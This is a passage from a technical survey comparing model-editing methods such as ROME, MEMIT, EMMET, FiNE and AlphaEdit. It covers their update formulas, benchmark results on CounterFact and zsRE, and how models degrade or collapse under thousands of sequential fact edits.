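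A neuron edit changes only a few columns of the matrix. If the neurons for those columns are inactive on another prompt, the layer's output on that prompt doesn't change. ROME's edit is simpler but affects every column.

### The original head-to-head results

The first comparison between neurons and a whole layer dates from 2022. In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues made single CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, using 7,500 records:

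| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 | 30.5 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 570.4 | 35.6 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 607.1 | 65.1 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 | 89.2 |

Knowledge Neurons barely changed the model's answers and made its text more repetitive. But this is only weak evidence that neurons are a bad place to edit. Dai and colleagues designed the method for BERT, and even there only about a third of the edits succeeded. The method also applies a fixed change without testing whether it produces the new answer, whereas ROME searches for a vector that does.

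For large numbers of facts, the standard comparison is the one in the MEMIT paper, where Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 |
| ROME, one fact at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT, one batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 |

ROME's overall score of 50.3 is a sign of collapse, even though it is higher than the unedited model's. A model with random preferences between the old and new answers would score about 50 on all three measures. The consistency score, which measures how closely the model's text resembles reference texts about the new answers, also fell from 29.4 to 3.3. On zsRE, the share of unrelated questions answered correctly fell from 27.0% to 0.9% with ROME, but only to 26.6% with MEMIT.

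ROME did well with up to 10 edits and declined from 32 onwards. With a few edits, it generalized better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity. Meng and colleagues thought ROME's exact constraint probably caused this.

MEMIT needed 7.44 hours in total, about 60% of ROME's time. Fine-tuning took only 29 minutes and MEND 98 seconds, but fine-tuning made the model's text extremely repetitive, and MEND left the model almost unchanged. For single edits, FiNE is faster than both layer methods, ROME and MEMIT. Pan and colleagues found that it was about four to six times as fast when they ran the models at 32-bit precision.

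The 10,000-fact test doesn't show why MEMIT does better, because the methods differ in batch size, exactness and number of layers all at once.

### EMMET and the shared objective

In "A Unified Framework for Model Editing", Gupta and colleagues separate these differences. They show that ROME and MEMIT minimize the same quantity, which they call the preservation-memorization objective. The preservation part is the change in the layer's output for the keys it already handles:

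‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖²

The memorization part makes the new keys return their new values. ROME requires Ŵk = v exactly, and MEMIT minimizes the squared error ‖ŴK − V‖² plus a preservation term weighted by λ.

The pairing of exact writing with single facts and approximate writing with batches is therefore a matter of history. Gupta and colleagues filled the gap with EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing in a Transformer), which imposes the exact condition on a whole batch:

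minimize ‖ŴK₀ − WK₀‖² subject to ŴK = V

The derivation follows ROME's, but with one vector of Lagrange multipliers for each fact. Collecting these vectors as the columns of Λ, and writing C for K₀K₀ᵀ, gives

(Ŵ − W)C = ΛKᵀ

so the update is ΛKᵀC⁻¹. Substituting it into the condition ŴK = V gives

Λ = (V − WK)(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹

and the complete update is

Δ = (V − WK)(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

For a single fact, K has only one column, *k*, and V has only one column, *v*. The matrix KᵀC⁻¹K shrinks to the number kᵀC⁻¹k, and inverting it means dividing by that number:

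Δ = (v − Wk)kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is ROME's update.

With 1,000 facts, KᵀC⁻¹K is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that measures how much the new keys overlap. If two facts have the same key, as the John Smith facts do, two of its rows are identical, so the matrix has no inverse. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* cites the risk of such conflicts among thousands of exact conditions as a reason MEMIT uses a softer version.

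Gupta and colleagues could invert the matrix in practice, but the result was often numerically unstable. They therefore added 0.1 to each entry on its diagonal. This small repair makes EMMET more like MEMIT than its name suggests, because a standard matrix identity lets us write MEMIT's update in the same form:

RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹ = R(KᵀC₀⁻¹K + I)⁻¹KᵀC₀⁻¹

Here R is V − WK, I is the identity matrix, and C₀ includes the weight λ. If EMMET uses the same C₀, the updates differ only in the number they add to the diagonal. We can see the effect in the two-neuron layer from the earlier sections, where kᵀC₀⁻¹k was 1.25:

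| Update | Added to the diagonal | How far the edited key moves towards its target |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, or EMMET without the repair | 0 | 1.25 / 1.25 = 100% |
| EMMET with the repair | 0.1 | 1.25 / 1.35 = 93% |
| MEMIT | 1 | 1.25 / 2.25 = 56% |

Adding 0.1 instead of 1 has exactly the same effect as running MEMIT with a λ one tenth as large. This fits a result in the paper's appendix, where EMMET and MEMIT reached the same peak score in all three models, but EMMET needed a larger preservation weight. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to EMMET's stronger constraint, which is an equivalent explanation.

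In the main tests, the two methods performed almost identically with batches of up to 10,000 facts. The researchers suggest that exact writing brings no benefit because the key is an approximation, averaged over several random prefixes. A simpler explanation, at least for EMMET with the repair, is that the two methods are algebraically the same update at different settings.

### What the extra layers contribute

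With the objective settled, Gupta and colleagues could vary the number of layers separately. They made single edits with 1,000 CounterFact facts, using r-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. These are the overall scores:

| Model | ROME, one layer | MEMIT, one layer | ROME, several layers | MEMIT, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.57 | 89.51 | 89.93 | 89.87 |
| GPT-J | 92.34 | 92.34 | 92.35 | 92.31 |
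| Llama-2-7B | 91.69 | 90.86 | 90.60 | 90.63 |

In the two GPT models, changing either the constraint or the number of layers changes the score by less than half a point. The same holds for the constraint in Llama-3-8B, a newer model. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, edited each of its layers in turn and got the best results at layer 1, where ROME scored 94.15 and MEMIT 94.10.

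On Llama-2, spreading the edit over five layers helped MEMIT's soft update more than it helped ROME. Success on rewordings rose from 91.7% to 98.0% for MEMIT and from 96.7% to 98.1% for ROME, which nearly closed the gap between them. However, specificity fell, from 82.8% to 77.8% for MEMIT.

Extra layers matter more for large batches, at least in the GPT models. GPT-J could hold up to 4,096 facts in a single layer, far more than the other two models. Gupta and colleagues say it is also easier to edit, which matters because most of MEMIT's original results come from GPT-J.

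The single-layer limit helps explain the results of the 10,000-fact test. ROME began to decline at 32 successive edits in GPT-J, but MEMIT could write 4,096 facts into a single layer of the same model. Most of MEMIT's advantage seems to come from calculating the edits together, because its batch formula accounts for the overlap between all the new keys. ROME's formula accounts only for the keys in ordinary text, so each new edit can disturb the earlier ones. MEMIT's approximate constraint is unlikely to be the main reason, since EMMET enforces its constraint more strictly and handles the same batches.

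Bigger batches sometimes work worse, though. When Yoon and colleagues wrote 4,096 facts into one layer of Llama-3, four successive batches of 1,024 worked better overall than a single batch. The results also depended on λ. With batches of 1,024, raising λ from 10,000 to 50,000 increased MEMIT's overall score from 73.5 to 86.5, mostly by improving specificity, but raising it to a million reduced the score to 40.7.

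When the objective is the same, choosing one layer or several makes little difference to a single edit. Using several layers mainly makes room for more facts, and how much this helps depends on the model. Choosing λ poorly can easily hurt the results more than choosing the wrong granularity.

### Newer comparisons with neuron methods

EMMET covers only the layer methods, because a change to a few chosen slots is a different kind of problem. The best direct comparison of all three granularities is the one by Pan and colleagues from 2025. The LLaMA-3 results, where FiNE did best, appeared earlier, and the results for the other two models show the same pattern. The columns give the percentage of successful edits, the percentage that also work with another name for the subject, and the percentage of other facts about the subject that stay the same:

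| Method | GPT-J: success | GPT-J: other name | GPT-J: unchanged | LLaMA-2: success | LLaMA-2: other name | LLaMA-2: unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.5 | 21.7 | – | 27.0 | 27.8 | – |
| Knowledge Neurons | 18.1 | 17.9 | 80.2 | 21.3 | 21.8 | 73.7 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 74.1 | 37.4 | 98.7 | 72.2 | 49.1 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 98.0 | 76.2 | 45.0 |
| PMET | 95.3 | 54.1 | 47.6 | 94.8 | 56.7 | 64.5 |
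| FiNE | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |

The 2022 ranking, with neurons far behind a whole layer, holds only for Knowledge Neurons. That method has the lowest success rate in this table, but FiNE, which also edits neurons, has the highest, so editing neurons cannot be why Knowledge Neurons failed on GPT-type models. FiNE replaced the fixed embedding with a search, as ROME had done for a layer, and the success rate rose from around 20% to nearly 100%. This improvement came with lower fluency. FiNE scored 546 in GPT-J, compared with 600 for ROME and 612 for the unedited model.

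In another experiment, Pan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of granularity by restricting FiNE to layer 5 of LLaMA-2, the layer that ROME edits. The two methods then did about equally well with other names for the subject (73.7% for FiNE and 72.2% for ROME), but FiNE left 80.2% of the other facts unchanged, compared with 49.1% for ROME. Changing only a few columns of the same matrix seems to protect other facts about the subject.

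The number of columns may not be the whole reason. ROME's key contains only the subject, whereas FiNE optimizes its slots for the full prompt. Its change can therefore act at the end of the prompt, where the model's activations already reflect whether the question is about a birthplace or an occupation. That alone would help the model keep its other answers about the same person. Testing a version of FiNE whose slots act only at the subject would separate this effect from that of the number of columns. A ROME-style edit at the last token of the prompt would not, since Meng and colleagues found that such edits generalize badly.

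The choice of neurons explains little of this protection, since FiNE left 89.4% of the other facts in LLaMA-2 unchanged even with randomly chosen neurons. The number of neurons has a modest effect. When Pan and colleagues raised it from one to 20 for each token of the old answer, edits generally carried over better to related questions, but slightly more of the other facts changed.

FiNE also handles many edits better than its design would suggest. Pan and colleagues made between 100 and 800 edits to GPT-J. ROME already performed poorly at 100 edits and failed beyond that. FiNE performed worse than it did on single edits but still worked, and it came close to MEMIT on four of the measures, including the one for other names of the subject. Editing many facts therefore doesn't strictly require changing whole matrices, as MEMIT does, although nobody has shown a neuron method writing 10,000 facts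 at once.

SCAN's lead over MEMIT in 2026 says little about granularity, because SCAN keeps its edits outside the model's weights.

### ROME and MEMIT on newer tests

For single edits, neither layer method is consistently ahead. The table above has ROME doing better with other names for the subject in GPT-J, and MEMIT doing better in LLaMA-2. Cao and colleagues made 120 CounterFact edits in 2026 and found a similar split:

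| Model | Method | Accuracy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME, layer 17 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT, layers 13 to 17 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | ROME, layer 5 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT, layers 4 to 8 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

ROME's large lead in GPT-2 XL is hard to attribute to the number of layers, because Gupta and colleagues edited the same layers of the same model and found no such gap. An update that is too weak would likely produce MEMIT's low generalization and very high specificity, so the setting of λ may be responsible.

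*Causal Path Alignment* (2025) measured how well edits preserve the subject's other relations. Whether ROME or MEMIT did better again depended on the model. ROME scored 45.7 and MEMIT 61.5 on one model, but ROME scored 70.7 and MEMIT 64.7 on another.

After the edited layers, the model also seems to process ROME and MEMIT edits in much the same way. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) measured how much each component of GPT-2 XL contributed to the new answer. A ROME edit made the signal at the edited layer about 35 times as strong as before, while MEMIT, which spreads the edit over five layers, made only modest changes at each. With both methods, the later attention layers gave too much weight to the edited information. After a MEMIT edit, those layers were the main reason the model favored the new answer.

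MEMIT's lead over ROME with large numbers of facts has held up better. In *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026), ROME had an efficacy of 9.6% and MEMIT 94.6% after 2,000 CounterFact edits to a model with 8 billion parameters. On zsRE the figures were 42.6% and 87.1%. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports 94.7% efficacy for MEMIT and 54.6% for ROME on CounterFact in GPT-2 XL. AlphaEdit, which like MEMIT edits several layers, reached 99.5%.

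Most of these tests score the probability of a given answer. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) instead let the edited models write freely and used another language model to judge whether the answers had the right meaning. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason step by step, but did not include a neuron method.

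All the methods that changed weights scored well below the nearly perfect results that earlier papers had reported for single edits. In the reasoning model, ROME gave the new answer to 36% of the edited zsRE questions and AlphaEdit to 43%. On reworded questions, ROME scored 42% and AlphaEdit 24%. SCR, a method that looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt, scored 85% on the edited questions and 84% on the reworded ones. Its lead over both editors was far larger than any difference between editing one layer and editing several. Unlike a weight edit, though, SCR makes each answer slower.

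## How much damage edits do as they accumulate

Most of the comparisons so far measured a model after a single edit or a single batch. Keeping a model up to date means editing it again whenever facts change, so it also has to keep working after hundreds or thousands of separate updates.

The damage from small edits adds up because each edit also changes the output for every key that overlaps with the edited key. In the two-neuron layer from the earlier sections, a ROME edit made the key (1, 1) return (3, 1), but it also made the key (1, 0) return (1.4, 0). Suppose a second edit should make (1, 0) return (1.4, 2). ROME does this exactly by adding (2, 0) to the second row of the matrix. This damages the first edit, because (1, 1) now returns (3, 3) instead of (3, 1).

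This happens because ROME's matrix C describes only the keys of ordinary text, not those of earlier edits. If we add the first key to C before the second edit, the same formula adds (2, −1) to the second row instead, and the first key returns (3, 2), which halves the error. Counting the first key nine times would reduce the error to a tenth of its original size.

### Slow forgetting, then sudden collapse

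In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) wrote four sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one fact at a time. About every ten edits, they checked how many earlier edits the model had lost. They also tested it on four language tasks: judging sentiment, recognizing paraphrases, drawing inferences and spotting ungrammatical sentences.

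With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model slowly lost older edits, made more mistakes about neighbouring subjects and got worse at the four tasks. After 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample, a single edit made it forget almost everything. Earlier edits disappeared, new ones began to fail, and the model could no longer do any of the tasks.

When MEMIT also wrote one fact at a time, it lasted for about 1,400 edits in GPT-J, and the model forgot roughly a third as many facts as with ROME. GPT-J maintained its performance on the four tasks throughout, but GPT-2 XL's performance fell, and it lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed. Measuring only the success rate of new edits would have missed this damage.

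### Single edits that wreck a model

Under ROME, the model collapsed because of edits to particular facts. When Gupta and colleagues applied one of these "disabling edits" to a fresh copy of the model, that copy collapsed too. On average, such an edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. The edits at which the model collapsed under MEMIT did not have this effect on a fresh copy, so that collapse depended on accumulated damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports that, in each of the three models tested, a single ROME edit from CounterFact could push perplexity above 1,000.

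The cause turned out to be an inconsistency in ROME's code, which Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found after looking in vain for a fault in the method's objective. ROME's formula uses the key *k*, averaged over several random prefixes. In two places, the code instead used the key from the prompt without any prefix, which we can call k₀:

Δ = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

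The substitution hardly matters when the two keys are similar, but when they are very different, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the update very large. In the two-neuron layer, *k* is (1, 1) and the correct denominator is 1.25. If k₀ were (4, −0.9), the denominator would be 0.25 × 4 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the same gap between target and output would produce an update 12.5 times as large.

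Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (also titled *The Fall of ROME*), found the same inconsistency independently and measured its effect. The last three columns give perplexity on a fixed set of texts, before editing and after the worst edit among the facts that cause collapse:

| Model | Denominator, normal facts | Denominator, collapse facts | Perplexity, no edit | Perplexity, ROME | Perplexity, consistent keys |
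|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

They also explained why editing only a few facts causes collapse. In nearly all the collapse cases for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, and its hidden states differ from those at any later position. A random prefix moves the subject to a later position, so the averaged key and the bare key are far apart. Llama models avoid this because their tokenizers put a special marker in front of every input, and they collapse in the same way when it is removed. Llama-2 also has 21 collapse cases of its own. Their subjects all end in a full stop, and they remain unexplained.

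Using the averaged key everywhere prevents the damage, but most of these edits still fail. Only 5.2% took effect in GPT-2 XL and 30.6% in GPT-J, because the test prompts had no prefix and so produced a different key. Adding a random prefix to the test prompts raised both figures to 100%, but success on reworded prompts stayed at 17% and 33%.

For ordinary facts the repair makes a large difference. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli call the version with averaged keys r-ROME and the version with only bare keys p-ROME. They made 5,000 successive CounterFact edits to GPT-J with each:

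| Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

At least some of ROME's very poor result in the 10,000-fact test of 2022 seems to come from a programming error. The result is therefore probably weaker evidence about editing one layer, or one fact at a time, than it first seemed.

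r-ROME prevents the sudden collapse but not the gradual damage. Gupta and colleagues measured its specificity at 80.6% on separate single edits, about 21 points higher than after the 5,000 successive edits. As edits accumulated, the weights kept moving away from their original values and performance on other tasks declined.

### How fast the weights can grow

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits for this drift. It measures the size of the edited matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

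If every edit ignores the earlier ones, as in ROME and MEMIT, each can add up to the same fixed amount, and the limit rises in proportion to the number of edits. It rises much more slowly if the method adds each edited key to the matrix that it inverts, as we did with C above. That matrix keeps growing, so its inverse shrinks, and the limit on the t-th update is proportional to 1/t. The total then grows like

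1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t ≤ 1 + log t

After 10,000 edits, this is at most about 10 times the limit for the first edit, compared with 10,000 times if every edit had the same limit.

These worst cases assume that keys and gaps stay within fixed bounds. That assumption fails near a collapse, because larger weights can produce larger keys in later layers. In the experiments, methods that kept no record of earlier edits usually failed after a few hundred single edits, while methods that kept one lasted for thousands. MEMIT with such a record broke down at around 6,000 edits, when its weights suddenly grew and its accuracy on sentiment fell sharply.

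### One large batch or many small ones

The Llama-3 study by Yoon and colleagues found a limit to the benefit of writing many facts at once, even though larger batches mean fewer separate updates that could interfere with each other. Batches of 1,024 worked better overall than smaller batches or a single batch of 4,096. The single large batch had the lowest efficacy and generalization but did better on neighbouring facts. EMMET showed the same pattern.

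This is probably because MEMIT's preservation term compares the new matrix with the current one, so it doesn't penalise drift from earlier batches. Splitting the facts into four batches therefore weakens the protection of old facts, even though λ stays the same. That should raise efficacy and damage neighbouring facts, as it did here. Yoon and colleagues also tuned λ at a batch size of 1,024, which favours that size in the comparison.

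Larger batches did better in later tests with more edits. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, made in batches of 1, 20 and 200. An edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction, and all the locate-then-edit methods had a record of earlier edits. As the batches grew, EMMET's efficacy rose from 54.6% to 86.5% and then 96.5%, and its accuracy on unrelated facts rose from 3.1% to 5.6% and then 7.2%.

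Both studies found that very small batches are harmful. Neither shows whether one batch of 10,000 edits would work better than fifty batches of 200, and the answer would depend on λ.

### Edits that contradict related facts

Some damage may come from the content of an edit, even if the update is small. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied this in an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings. Each ring has eight relations, which name the neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. They trained a two-layer transformer on chains of these facts, and its hidden states for the entities also formed rings.

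They then changed individual facts with ROME. Suppose a ring runs 1, 2, 3, 4, and an edit makes 3 the next entity after 1. For the ring to remain consistent, the entity two steps after 1 should now be 4 and the entity before 3 should be 1, but the edit specifies neither change.

The edits distorted the rings in the model's hidden states and sometimes destroyed them. The model also got worse at recalling other facts and at inferring facts it had never seen directly. The distortion was greater when the new answer was further from the old one along the ring. Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering, and found similar effects in Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about the days of the week.

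The link between the distorted rings and the lost abilities is mainly a correlation, and most facts about universities or actors are not part of such rigid structures. But the effect of distance suggests that tests with deliberately false facts, such as CounterFact, may exaggerate the damage from ordinary updates, because a country's new president, for example, is usually closer to the old one than Glasgow is to Ankara.

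### AlphaEdit: writing only where old keys do not reach

MEMIT weighs new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this compromise by allowing only changes that leave the outputs for the old keys as they are. The method has three steps:

1. **Find the unused directions.** Collect 100,000 keys from Wikipedia as the columns of K₀, and calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the old keys use that direction.
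2. **Build a projection.** Keep only the eigenvectors with eigenvalues of practically zero. If these are the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ removes every other direction from a vector.
3. **Write the new facts through the projection.** Replace the update Δ with ΔP and look for the Δ that fits the new facts best.

If the eigenvalues are exactly zero, PK₀ = 0, and therefore

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The old keys return exactly what they did before, however large Δ is. The directions in U form what Fang and colleagues call the null space of the old knowledge. Since the projection already protects that knowledge, the objective no longer needs MEMIT's preservation term:

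minimize ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

K₁ and V₁ contain the new keys and values. The second term keeps the update small. K_p contains the keys from earlier edits, so the third term protects those edits. The solution is

ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the gap for each new fact, as in MEMIT.

In two dimensions, suppose that all the old keys lie along (1, 0). The only unused direction is (0, 1), so P turns any vector (a, b) into (0, b). We start again with the identity matrix and want the key (1, 1) to return (3, 1), a change of (2, 0). If we ignore the penalty on the size of the update, AlphaEdit adds (0, 2) to the first row:

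| Key | Before | After AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited key | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 0), an old key | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), the unused direction | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |

With the penalty, the update is half as large and the edited key returns (2, 1), but the old key is still unaffected.

The method can also run out of unused directions. In the example, the first edit took the only one, so another edit with a different key would have to use the same direction and would disturb the first edit. A real model has many more unused directions, but their number is still limited.

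The protection is also only approximate. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit treats any below 0.01 as zero, even though the old keys have small components in those directions. If nothing like a fact occurred in the Wikipedia sample, its key may point in an unused direction, and the fact then has no protection.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. On CounterFact, these were the results in percent:

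| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit kept Llama-3's scores on six general language tests near their original level through 3,000 edits, while the scores for the other methods were close to zero after 2,000. But Llama-3's specificity fell by 21.6 points, so AlphaEdit evidently left many neighbouring facts unprotected.

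The projection is only part of the reason AlphaEdit is stable. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, methods without a term for earlier edits, including a version of AlphaEdit, typically failed after a few hundred single edits. This term, K_p, seems essential for long sequences, and other methods can use it too.

### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. This is the efficacy they measured on CounterFact:

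| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The scores near 50% again suggest random preferences. Suresh and Hariharan suggest the unused directions may have filled up by 5,000 edits, but this is hard to reconcile with GPT-J's recovery, and they say the result may be an artefact of the evaluation. Their general tests also suggest an artefact, since GPT-J declined only gradually on them and did not collapse at 5,000 edits.

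The general tests are better evidence of lasting damage. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a text, its score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones.

AlphaEdit's results varied widely across newer models. It reached 99.8% efficacy on CounterFact in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% in Gemma-2-2B, where accuracy on the edited zsRE questions fell to 0.4%. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the hidden state, which may violate the method's assumptions. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that model already scored close to chance before editing, so the test setup could be at fault.

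Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text even when their efficacy was high. They fixed one error in the text-generation code, which improved the output of the unedited models but not the edited ones. They could not determine whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem.

### Recomputing the best edit for all facts so far

Three papers from November 2026 change different parts of the calculation. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* keeps MEMIT's objective but applies it to every fact edited so far, always starting from the original weights W₀. This gives the same matrix as writing all the facts in one batch, without having to store every old key separately. If we give the new facts a weight of 1, the update for a new key *k* is

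new W = W + [r − (W − W₀)k]kᵀA⁻¹

Here *r* is the change that the original model would need for this fact, and A is MEMIT's covariance matrix plus the sum of kkᵀ over all edited keys, including the new one. The term (W − W₀)k is the change that earlier edits have already made to the output for this key. Subtracting it corrects for that drift, and the upper limit on the size of the weights then no longer depends on the number of edits. Leaving it out gives the rule that has a record of earlier edits but doesn't correct for drift.

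Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. These are the CounterFact results for Qwen3-8B, in percent except for the last row:

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answer is the top prediction | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| Also for rewordings | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Unrelated facts correct | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| MMLU | 72.5 | 70.5 |
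| Sentiment test | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| Weight norm of layer 4 | 170 | 212 |

General abilities declined only slightly. The weights in layer 4 kept growing, but the increase per thousand edits fell from 7 to 3, which is consistent with their approaching a limit.

The match with batch editing is exact only for one layer, or for several layers with independent targets. In MEMIT's usual procedure, changing layer 4 alters the keys in layer 5, so the result can differ from a true batch edit. Rounding errors can add to the difference.

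### Protecting the busiest directions more strongly

*Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* changes the preservation term. Its method, GEDIT, finds the directions that account for most of the variation in ordinary keys, for example 85% of it, and forbids changes along them. It penalizes changes along the remaining directions according to how much ordinary keys use them. AlphaEdit also forbids changes along the directions that old keys use, but it selects those directions by a fixed cutoff and treats the rest alike.

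GEDIT also sets the strength of this penalty separately for each edit, so that every edit moves the same fraction of the way to its target. That fraction is *s* / (1 + *s*), so if *s* is 2, each edit moves two thirds of the way. With MEMIT's fixed λ, *s* varies from key to key, so some edits are too weak and others are stronger than necessary.

The tests covered 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, in three orders. At a batch size of 1, AlphaEdit collapsed to zero efficacy on CounterFact in Llama-3. When Liu and colleagues added GEDIT's protected directions to AlphaEdit, its efficacy after 10,000 edits was 77.8%. Adding only the adjustable penalty delayed the collapse from 2,000 to 5,000 edits.

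After 10,000 single edits to GPT-J, GEDIT preserved unrelated facts better than any other method in the comparison, but accuracy on them still fell by more than half, from 14.3% to 6.1%.

### Making the targets overlap less

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, left MEMIT's weight update alone and changed the search for the target vector. Their method, Sparse Target Optimization (STO), adds a penalty on the absolute size of every entry in the required change:

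loss = MEMIT's loss + λ₁ · (|r₁| + |r₂| + …)

This pushes unimportant entries towards zero and leaves the large ones mostly intact. The reason for doing so comes from a formula for the overlap between two separate updates, *a* and *b*:

overlap = (r_a · r_b) × (u_a · u_b)

Here r_a and r_b are the required changes, and u_a and u_b are the rows that MEMIT calculates from the two keys. If the required changes have few entries in common, the overlap is small even when the keys are similar.

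Two edits with zero overlap in this sense can still interfere with each other. In the two-neuron example at the start of this section, the required changes, (2, 0) and (0, 2), were at right angles, but the second edit still moved the first key's output from (3, 1) to (3, 3). It preserved the component that the first edit had changed but altered the other one.

Chen and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts in a single batch into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B, and later increased the number to 10,000. On 2,000 CounterFact facts in Qwen2.5, STO raised the share of correct new answers from 92.3% to 99.9%. The share of other prompts that kept their top prediction after editing rose from 41.9% to 70.0%, but in GPT-2 XL it rose only from 62.9% to 67.1%.

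These experiments show that better targets reduce interference within a batch. They did not apply updates one after another, so they don't show how long a model keeps working under repeated edits. STO also works with AlphaEdit. Together they preserved 75.4% of the top predictions in GPT-2 XL, compared with 60.5% for AlphaEdit alone.

### Where the limit lies

Whether a method edits neurons, one layer or several layers explains little of the collapse. r-ROME edits the same single layer as ROME, but a model survived 5,000 edits with r-ROME that ruined it with the original ROME code. MEMIT, which edits several layers, can fail after a few hundred edits made one at a time, yet a different update rule for the same layers lasts for 10,000. Neuron methods are harder to judge because Pan and colleagues tested FiNE with at most 800 edits.

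Most of the damage therefore comes from the update rule. The damage falls sharply when the rule uses consistent keys, keeps a record of earlier edits and corrects for past drift.

A matrix's fixed size also limits how many edits it can store exactly. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so one output matrix can return independently chosen values for at most 14,336 keys, even if it stores nothing else. The model can answer more questions than that correctly, because an answer can be right when the layer's output is only approximately right. LocFT-BF, for example, taught a model 100,000 facts, although many did not carry over to rewordings.

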